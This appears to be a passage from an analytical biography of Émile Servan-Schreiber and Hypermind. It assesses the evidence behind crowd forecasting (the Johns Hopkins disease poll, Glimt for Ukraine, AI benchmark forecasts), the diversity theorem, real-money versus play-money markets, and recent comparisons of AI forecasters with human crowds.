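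Servan-Schreiber also ran one of the three markets and did the measuring himself, so a larger test by someone else would be useful. Hypermind's *Learn more about the science of collective intelligence* lists *Debunking Three Myths About Crowd-Based Forecasting*, a conference paper he presented in 2017, but no independent replication. The four events show that a small play-money market can sometimes beat large betting markets, but they are too few to outweigh Rosenbloom and Notz's finding that real-money markets did better on events outside sport.

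### Forecasting disease outbreaks

The best-documented test of the company's methods began in January 2019, when the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security hired Hypermind to run a prediction poll on infectious diseases. The poll lasted 15 months and covered 61 questions about 19 diseases, such as how many cases a country would report by a certain date. Sell and colleagues, who included Servan-Schreiber and his co-founder Maurice Balick, published the results in 2021.

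The 562 participants included 132 skilled forecasters from Hypermind. About 54% of all participants were public-health professionals, and another 15% worked in other health fields. Servan-Schreiber has since given higher figures for public-health professionals. In his lecture he put their share at 70%, which is roughly the share for all health workers, and in his 2026 article he wrote that there were 500 of them, when there were about 300.

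Participants gave a probability for each possible answer and could change them at any time. Each day, the platform scored their latest forecasts, and participants gained points if they did better than the median score and lost points if they did worse. After making a first forecast on a question, they could see a simple version of the crowd's forecast, but not the full version, which gave more weight to people who updated often and had good records, kept only the most recent 30% of forecasts, averaged them and extremized the result.

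Sell and colleagues compared the crowd with its members on the 54 questions that opened after Hypermind's forecasters had joined:

| Forecast | Average Brier score (lower is better) | Participants who did better |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal probability for every answer | 0.465 | About half |
| Simple average of all forecasts | 0.331 | 6 |
| Average of the most recent 30% | 0.276 | 3 |
| Full weighted formula | 0.245 | 0 |

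The median participant did no better than chance, but a simple average of everyone's forecasts beat about 99% of participants (all but six), and nobody beat the full formula. Plain averaging, which requires no sophisticated algorithm, accounted for most of the improvement over chance (0.134 of the total 0.220). Dropping old forecasts added 0.055, and the weights and extremizing together added 0.031.

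The average participant forecast on only ten questions, which complicates the comparison between the crowd and individuals. For the contest rankings, the platform gave people the median score for the days before their first forecast on a question. If the comparison with the crowd filled gaps in the same way, occasional participants had little chance of beating the crowd, however good they were. This does not affect the comparison with chance. The crowd's score was 48% better than chance over all 61 questions, and worse on only six. The crowd was also well calibrated, with a reliability of 0.0015 when Sell and colleagues grouped the probabilities in steps of five points.

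Chance is easy to beat, however, and the study did not test the crowd against a statistical model, or even against a simple rule that extends the latest trend in reported cases. It also did not show that the crowd could help in places with poor reporting, where help is most needed. Sell and colleagues struggled to write any questions about such places, and they thought that forecasters did better where official data were frequent and reliable.

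The contest was still running when Covid-19 appeared, and the crowd correctly forecast its explosive spread. On several questions, the organisers' answer options did not go high enough. According to Servan-Schreiber, Tara Kirk Sell later told Congress that the crowd typically forecast outcomes correctly about three weeks ahead. This fits the published figures: the average question stayed open for 47 days, and on average the right answer became the crowd's permanent favourite 46% of the way through, which leaves about 25 days. The three weeks are the time left before a question closed, not a lead over health agencies in foreseeing outbreaks.

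The study also bears on the dispute about amateurs and experts. Five of the ten best participants came from Hypermind's panel, which supplied under a quarter of all participants. Seven of the ten worked in health, and the winner was one of the few people who belonged to both groups. Arb reports that in an unpublished extension of the study, a crowd of skilled forecasters beat a crowd of health professionals by only about 3%. Arb knew of no other study that had compared two such crowds.

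### A crowd that missed: AI benchmarks

Hypermind's forecasters did much worse on the progress of artificial intelligence. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid for a contest on Hypermind to predict the best AI scores on four benchmarks each June from 2022 to 2025. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that the best score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, was 6.9% in 2021. The crowd forecast 12.7% for June 2022, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, it forecast 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. Both results were far outside the range the crowd had thought likely. Video recognition also improved somewhat faster than forecast, while resistance to deliberately altered images improved somewhat more slowly. Hypermind's interface limited how much uncertainty people could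 express, which may explain part of the MMLU miss. Steinhardt thought most AI researchers would have done even worse. A year later, *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reported that the MATH result of 69.6% fell within Hypermind's range but that MMLU was again far outside it. Steinhardt ranked Hypermind last among the groups he compared. By the end of 2024, leading models scored above 90% on both tests. Forecasters in a later survey were more accurate on FrontierMath, a much harder mathematics test. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that their median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%.

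### Glimt

In early 2025 the Swedish Defence Research Agency launched Glimt, a public prediction poll on Hypermind's Prescience platform, as part of Sweden's aid to Ukraine. Posters in the Stockholm metro described rush-hour passengers as Sweden's new weapon. According to Nordic Defence Sector's *FOI launches tool for crowd forecasting*, the agency developed Glimt with Ukraine and opened it to people anywhere, whatever their background.

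Ukrainian government analysts choose the questions. They have asked how many missiles will hit Kyiv, which town Russia will take next, how high Russian inflation will go and who will win the next Hungarian election. About 20,000 people have taken part, including hundreds from Hypermind's panel, and Sweden sends the combined forecasts to the Ukrainians every week. Servan-Schreiber said that the forecasts complement the analysts' own work, and that the crowd had been right on 76% of the 55 questions resolved by November 2025.

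That is about 42 questions out of 55. Even if the questions were unrelated, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to 86%. A bigger problem is that the figure has no baseline. If "right" means that the crowd's favourite answer came true, 76% would be impressive on questions with four equally likely answers, where guessing would give 25%, but poor on yes-or-no questions about dramatic events if always answering "no" would have been right 85% of the time.

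Questions about a war are often of the second kind, because most weeks resemble the week before. In late October 2025, France 24's *Sweden’s crowd-forecasting platform ‘Glimt’ helps Ukraine make wartime predictions* (2025) reported that 91% of Glimt's forecasters expected the war to last into 2026. They were right, but most people who followed the news expected the same, because only ten weeks of the year were left and there was little hope of a quick peace.

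A success rate also leaves out the probabilities, which are the main product of a prediction poll. A crowd that gives its favourites an average probability of 76% should be right 76% of the time. If it gives them an average of 95% but is right only 76% of the time, it is badly overconfident, and an analyst who relied on it would unknowingly take risks. Brier scores would show the difference, especially if compared with those of a simple rule such as "nothing changes" or of the Ukrainian analysts themselves.

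Other forecasting platforms could also provide a baseline. In 2025 Glimt, the RAND Forecasting Initiative and Metaculus began asking their forecasters the same questions about a ceasefire in Ukraine. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Ukraine ceasefire collaboration*, Glimt's crowd gave a 69% chance that a ceasefire reached that year would last less than 30 days, and RAND's gave 58%. Metaculus forecasters were split between a collapse within 30 days and a truce of more than 90 days. Once enough shared questions have resolved, disagreements like this can show which crowd is more accurate. In his July 2026 article, Servan-Schreiber still put the number of volunteers at 20,000 and gave no newer figure for their accuracy.

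## Present role and writing on collective intelligence and AI

Servan-Schreiber is chief executive of Hypermind and a co-founder of The Forecasting Machine, which sells AI forecasts. He also teaches collective intelligence at IE University in Madrid and at Mohammed VI Polytechnic University in Morocco, where Hypermind helped found a School of Collective Intelligence in 2019. According to Agenda Pública, Hypermind and the Spanish public-affairs firm beBartlet announced an alliance in March 2026 to use Hypermind's tools in consulting across Europe.

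He set out his ideas about groups in his 2018 book *Supercollectif* (Fayard) and returned to them in his November 2025 lecture. The byline of his July 2026 article also credits him with *Supercollective Intelligence*, presumably an English version of the book.

### Numbers and organisation

The lecture begins by comparing a termite colony with a human brain. A termite has about 250,000 neurons, so a colony of a million has about 250 billion, three times as many as a human brain. Together the termites can build a mound with arches and columns that none of them could design. But a brain does far more with fewer neurons because they are better connected. Servan-Schreiber concludes that numbers help but organisation determines how much, and he says that crowds left to themselves are naturally stupid.

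His main human example is a contest that the statistician Francis Galton studied in 1906, in which 787 people at an agricultural fair guessed how much meat an ox would yield. The guesses ranged from about 400 to 700 kilograms. Their median was off by 5 kilograms and their mean by only half a kilogram. For *Supercollectif*, Servan-Schreiber went back to Galton's data and tried smaller crowds. The average person was wrong by 4.5%. Averaging ten guesses cut the error to about a third of that, and averaging 100 cut it to about a third of what remained. When errors are independent, the error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of guesses, and the square root of ten is about 3.2.

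Servan-Schreiber gives three conditions for a wise crowd, close to those in Surowiecki's *The Wisdom of Crowds*. Its members must have different opinions and form them independently, and an objective method must combine those opinions. He recommends a vote for choosing, an average for estimating and bets for forecasting. He opposes seeking consensus because people in a group tend to conform.

During the lecture, Servan-Schreiber demonstrated how much the method of combining answers matters. He showed the audience a picture made of 277 small figures and asked how many there were. The most popular answer was 300 to 350, chosen by 33%, so a vote would have been wrong. Only 26% chose the correct range, 250 to 300, but the median answer fell within it because 35% guessed lower and 39% guessed higher.

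### The diversity theorem

To explain why averaging works, Servan-Schreiber uses a theorem that the American social scientist Scott Page presented in *The Difference* (2007). If the crowd's guess is the mean of its members' guesses, then

(crowd − truth)² = average of (individual − truth)² − average of (individual − crowd)²

Collective error equals average individual error minus diversity, with all three measured as squared differences. This follows because each person's error, before squaring, is the difference between her guess and the crowd's guess plus the difference between the crowd's guess and the truth. Squaring these sums and averaging them gives diversity plus collective error. The cross term is zero because differences from a mean add up to zero.

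Suppose the truth is 100 and three people guess 80, 110 and 125. Their mean is 105, which is closer to the truth than any of the three guesses. The squared error of the mean is 25. The average squared error of the individual guesses is 375, and their diversity, meaning their average squared distance from the mean, is 350. The collective error is the difference between the two, 375 − 350 = 25.

Servan-Schreiber told his audience that the less people agree, the more likely the group is to be right. The theorem does not imply this. If the third person guesses 155 instead of 125, diversity rises from 350 to 950, but average individual error rises further, from 375 to 1,175. The collective error therefore rises from 25 to 225, and the person who guessed 110 is more accurate than the crowd. More disagreement helps only if it increases diversity by more than it increases average individual error.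 The theorem does guarantee that the crowd's squared error is never larger than the average squared error of its members, because diversity cannot be negative.

The theorem also does not explain why independence matters. For that one needs a different formula, which gives the error to expect from a crowd of N people:

expected squared error = bias² + ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/N

Here bias is the error that everyone shares, σ is the typical size of a person's remaining error, and ρ is the correlation between two people's errors. If σ = 20, there is no bias and errors are independent (ρ = 0), the average of 100 people's estimates has a typical error of 2. If ρ is 0.25 instead, the typical error is about 10, and adding more people cannot bring it below 10.

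One of Servan-Schreiber's own examples suggests that real crowds have this problem. He cites Jacobson and colleagues (2011), who compared how accurately law students and experienced lawyers predicted the outcomes of trials. A lawyer was twice as accurate as a student. If the students' errors had been unbiased and independent, averaging four students' predictions would have matched one lawyer. It took 14, so the students probably shared some of their mistakes. It took 43 students to beat two lawyers. Diversity can replace expertise, as he says, but it takes many more people than it would if their errors were independent.

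### Do groups with more women score higher?

For small groups, Servan-Schreiber relies on Woolley and colleagues (2010), who gave a range of tasks to 699 people in groups of two to five. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, which Woolley and colleagues took as evidence of a general collective intelligence, like the general intelligence that IQ tests measure in individuals. When he asked his audience what raises it most, 70% chose group cohesion, which had no significant effect. He gave these correlations:

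| Feature of the group | Correlation with its score |
| --- | --- |
| Average individual intelligence | 0.15 |
| Highest individual intelligence | 0.19 |
| Proportion of women | 0.23 |
| Equal sharing of speaking time | 0.41 |

A correlation of 0.23 is modest, since it means the proportion of women accounts for about 5% of the variation in scores (0.23 squared). The study had fewer than 200 groups, too few to show that 0.23 was really higher than 0.19, so it does not establish that the proportion of women matters more than having one very intelligent member.

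Servan-Schreiber attributes the effect of women on collective intelligence mainly to more equal speaking time, and partly to better listening. Woolley and colleagues put more weight on the second explanation. Women did slightly better on a test of social sensitivity, in which people judge what someone is feeling from a photograph of their eyes, and this difference largely accounted for the effect.

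Credé and Howardson (2017) reanalysed data from this line of research and concluded that the evidence for a general factor was weak. If they are right, a group has no single "IQ" for women to raise, although women might still help with particular tasks. Riedl and colleagues (2021), including Woolley, responded with data from 22 studies and 1,356 groups. They found the general factor again, and found that the proportion of women predicted it through members' social perceptiveness. They also found that how a group worked together mattered more than its members' individual skill.

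The later data support Servan-Schreiber's broader point that organisation matters. They give less reason to choose members by sex than by social perceptiveness. He largely agrees, saying that the female advantage is only statistical and that many men do better on the test than most women. He also reports a correlation of about 0.52 in 2023 between the share of women in large French companies and their operating profitability, but this evidence is weaker because profitable companies may find it easier to recruit women.

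### Betting on policy

The last chapter of *Supercollectif* applies collective forecasting to government. It builds on Robin Hanson's proposal to separate what people want from what they predict. Citizens would agree on a goal, such as a pension system that lasts, and then bet on whether each reform would achieve it. If the bets gave one reform a 75% chance and another 50%, the government would have a good reason to choose the first. Servan-Schreiber calls this "predictocracy" and has little hope that anyone will adopt it soon.

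The bets might be misleading, however, because they estimate the chance of success *if* the government adopts a reform, rather than the reform's effect. Suppose traders think a government would raise the retirement age only when the economy is strong. Because pensions do well in a strong economy, traders will give the reform a high chance of success even if they think it does nothing. Astral Codex Ten's July 2026 blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* calls this problem fatal for conditional markets, because no wording of the bet can express the causal question.

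### Does forecasting need real money?

In a July 2026 article for Bloomberg Opinion, Servan-Schreiber responds to scandals at Kalshi and Polymarket, the leading real-money prediction markets. He lists suspected insider trading on military operations, manipulated temperature readings and threats to journalists. He disputes the claim, made by the platforms' defenders, that forecasts are accurate only when traders have money at risk. He concludes that design matters more than money, citing the 2003 football experiment, the Hypermind market's record and the Johns Hopkins study.

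His best argument is that without real money, influence goes to people with good forecasting records rather than to rich people. He and his co-authors had already suggested this after the football experiment. People also have reasons other than money to take part. He told Agenda Pública that when Google runs a market on the number of bugs in Gmail, its well-paid employees care less about money than about a T-shirt naming them the company's best forecaster.

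In 2008, 22 economists, including Kenneth Arrow and Thomas Schelling, supported the case for real money in *Science*, calling prediction markets a "potent research tool" and asking governments to loosen their restrictions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prediction Markets Get a Lot Wrong, and One Thing Right* (2026). But the evidence quoted in the Bloomberg Law article compares markets with polls, company experts and weather forecasts, not with play-money markets.

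*3 Good Things Prediction Markets Can Do For Us*, from the advocacy group Consumer Choice Center, is a more direct answer to Servan-Schreiber. It argues that markets work because people can profit from private information by trading on it. Suppose that finding out whether a factory is running requires $2,000 of satellite images. Someone may buy them if she can make $10,000 by trading on what she learns, but she will not buy them for a share of the $5,000 that the Hypermind market distributes in a year. Rosenbloom and Notz found that real-money markets did better on events outside sport, which fits this argument. Servan-Schreiber's article does not mention their finding.

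Real money can attract effort. Astral Codex Ten reports that the founder of an AI forecasting company said his system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. However, he could make that much only because many of Kalshi's prices were wrong. Paying for private information also encourages the insider trading that Servan-Schreiber complains about, since the owners of the most valuable information often have no right to use it.

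He could have pointed to another weakness of real-money markets. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* points out that a story must already be big before it attracts enough traders to give a useful probability, and that markets on health and climate have not done well. A sponsor can pay a panel to forecast an obscure question that few people would bet on, as Johns Hopkins did with infectious diseases. Real-money markets are therefore most useful where research is expensive and many people want to trade, while polls are most useful where a sponsor needs an answer that the public does not care about.

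Servan-Schreiber goes too far when he calls the alternatives "immune to the manipulation and fraud" of the betting platforms. Small prizes leave little to gain from fraud, but some people want to change the published probability. He told Agenda Pública that manipulation of a prediction market before the last US presidential election had worked and may have given Donald Trump a psychological advantage. The same manipulation would cost no money in a play-money market, although weighting forecasts by people's track records would make it harder.

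### Collective intelligence in a box

Servan-Schreiber has worked on combining people and machines since at least 2017, when Lumenogic joined an IARPA programme on the subject. He now calls AI "collective intelligence in a box". In his view, the algorithms have changed little in forty years, and AI began to work because people put so much of their knowledge online. He concludes that AI has no future without fresh human thought. He says models that learned mainly from one another's output would lose their intelligence within two generations, so AI companies will have to protect the diversity of human thinking.

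He is right that language models get most of what they know from people, but that does not establish his conclusion by itself. Developers can keep the older human texts and filter machine-written text. Forecasting models can also learn from events. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review by the forecasting platform Metaculus, describes projects that improved smaller models by training them on the outcomes of past forecasting questions.

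Models can also produce ideas that nobody gave them. The forecaster Robert de Neufville used to think they were not very good at working near the frontier of human knowledge. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he writes that this is clearly no longer true, now that they can solve important open problems in mathematics.

### The Forecasting Machine

Hypermind began developing an automated forecaster in 2024 and spun it out the following year as a separate company, TFM Ventures. Hypermind's *The Forecasting Machine* explains that the system was built because there are far too few trained forecasters for all the things worth forecasting. The system collects current news from around the world, has several leading AI models make forecasts from it, combines their answers and updates the result automatically. Servan-Schreiber says it is about 100 times faster than people and much cheaper.

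The news matters because a model's knowledge stops when its training ends. The Metaculus review cites a live test in which another system's Brier score became 3.6 times worse without search. Combining models' forecasts helps for the same reason as combining people's. Suppose two models give an event probabilities of 60% and 80%, and it happens. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. Their mean forecast of 70% has a squared error of 0.09, and the difference of 0.01 is the diversity of their forecasts.

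Models trained on much the same text also share mistakes, which limits the gain from combining them. Some developers therefore include xAI's Grok because its errors are less like those of the other models. Asking one model to answer as several characters helped little or not at all, according to the same review.

An early version of the machine contributed to work for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that advises governments on policy. Its Strategic Foresight Unit hired Hypermind in 2024 to forecast the risks and benefits of AI up to 2030. The OECD described the exercise as experimental and planned to compare AI experts with superforecasters (OECD, 2024). Hypermind says the results, published in the OECD report *Futures of Global AI Governance*, combined forecasts from its best human forecasters and its machine. It is too early to judge the machine's accuracy from these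 forecasts, since they run to 2030. Rafał Kierzenkowski, who heads the OECD unit, has praised such systems for their scale and speed.

### Has AI caught up with the crowd?

In March 2026 Servan-Schreiber said that AI could forecast as well as "a diverse crowd of smart humans" and would be better within six months to a year. He thought superforecasters might stay ahead for another year or two. He has a commercial interest in the first claim, but independent comparisons mostly support it.

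In mid-2025, Lu's *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* found that the best models appeared to beat the human crowd on 464 Metaculus questions but did significantly worse than superforecasters. That October, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a similar ranking on ForecastBench, the institute's test of AI forecasters. Superforecasters still led, but the public's median forecast had fallen from second place to 22nd in a year.

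Metaculus has since run the closest thing to a direct contest. Each season, it compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the same questions, before anyone knows the answers. A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. On a yes-or-no question, a lead of 20 points is roughly the difference between assigning the right answer a probability of 61% and assigning it 50%.

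| Season | Bot team's average score |
| --- | --- |
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The latest results, published on 1 December in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), are too close to show which team is better. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, far worse than the best ten bots, which also supports Servan-Schreiber's view that large groups need organisation.

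The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would do on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected to these estimates and added that those superforecasters had worked largely alone, although they do better in teams. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but both objections are reasonable. The Metaculus contest avoids the first problem because its professionals answer new questions each season.

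A third objection matters more for Servan-Schreiber's argument. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and the AI systems can see the market price. Good Judgment notes that one older model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked the rankings in August and found that no forecaster, human or AI, had reliably beaten those prices. An AI that copies a market is as accurate as the crowd only because it reuses the crowd's forecast. This supports his view that AI depends on human collective intelligence, but it means that matching the crowd's accuracy does not show that AI could replace the crowd.

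Even so, the Metaculus results suggest that he was, if anything, too cautious about superforecasters. The bots tied with ten professionals within months, and that is a higher standard than the diverse crowd in his claim. The ForecastBench results show what AI forecasters can do, but they don't show how accurate The Forecasting Machine is, because the leading systems came from other companies, including Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind.

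### What people are still for

Servan-Schreiber now gives a different reason for asking people to forecast. He told Agenda Pública that a company can use AI to scan for future risks, but people still have to organise and act together, and thinking about the future makes them better informed about the present. He describes Glimt as both a source of forecasts and a way to keep Europeans engaged with the war in Ukraine. He also thinks leaders must still choose the questions, set the rules and make the decisions.

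This claim is about how forecasting affects the people who take part, so it cannot be tested with accuracy scores. A test would have to compare participants with similar people who did not take part, to see whether the participants learned more or stayed interested longer.

It also complicates his plans for the press. He wants newspapers to turn their readers into communities of forecasters and sell companies access to the readers' predictions. Companies will have less reason to pay for these if AI products, including his own, can provide equally good forecasts at a fraction of the cost.
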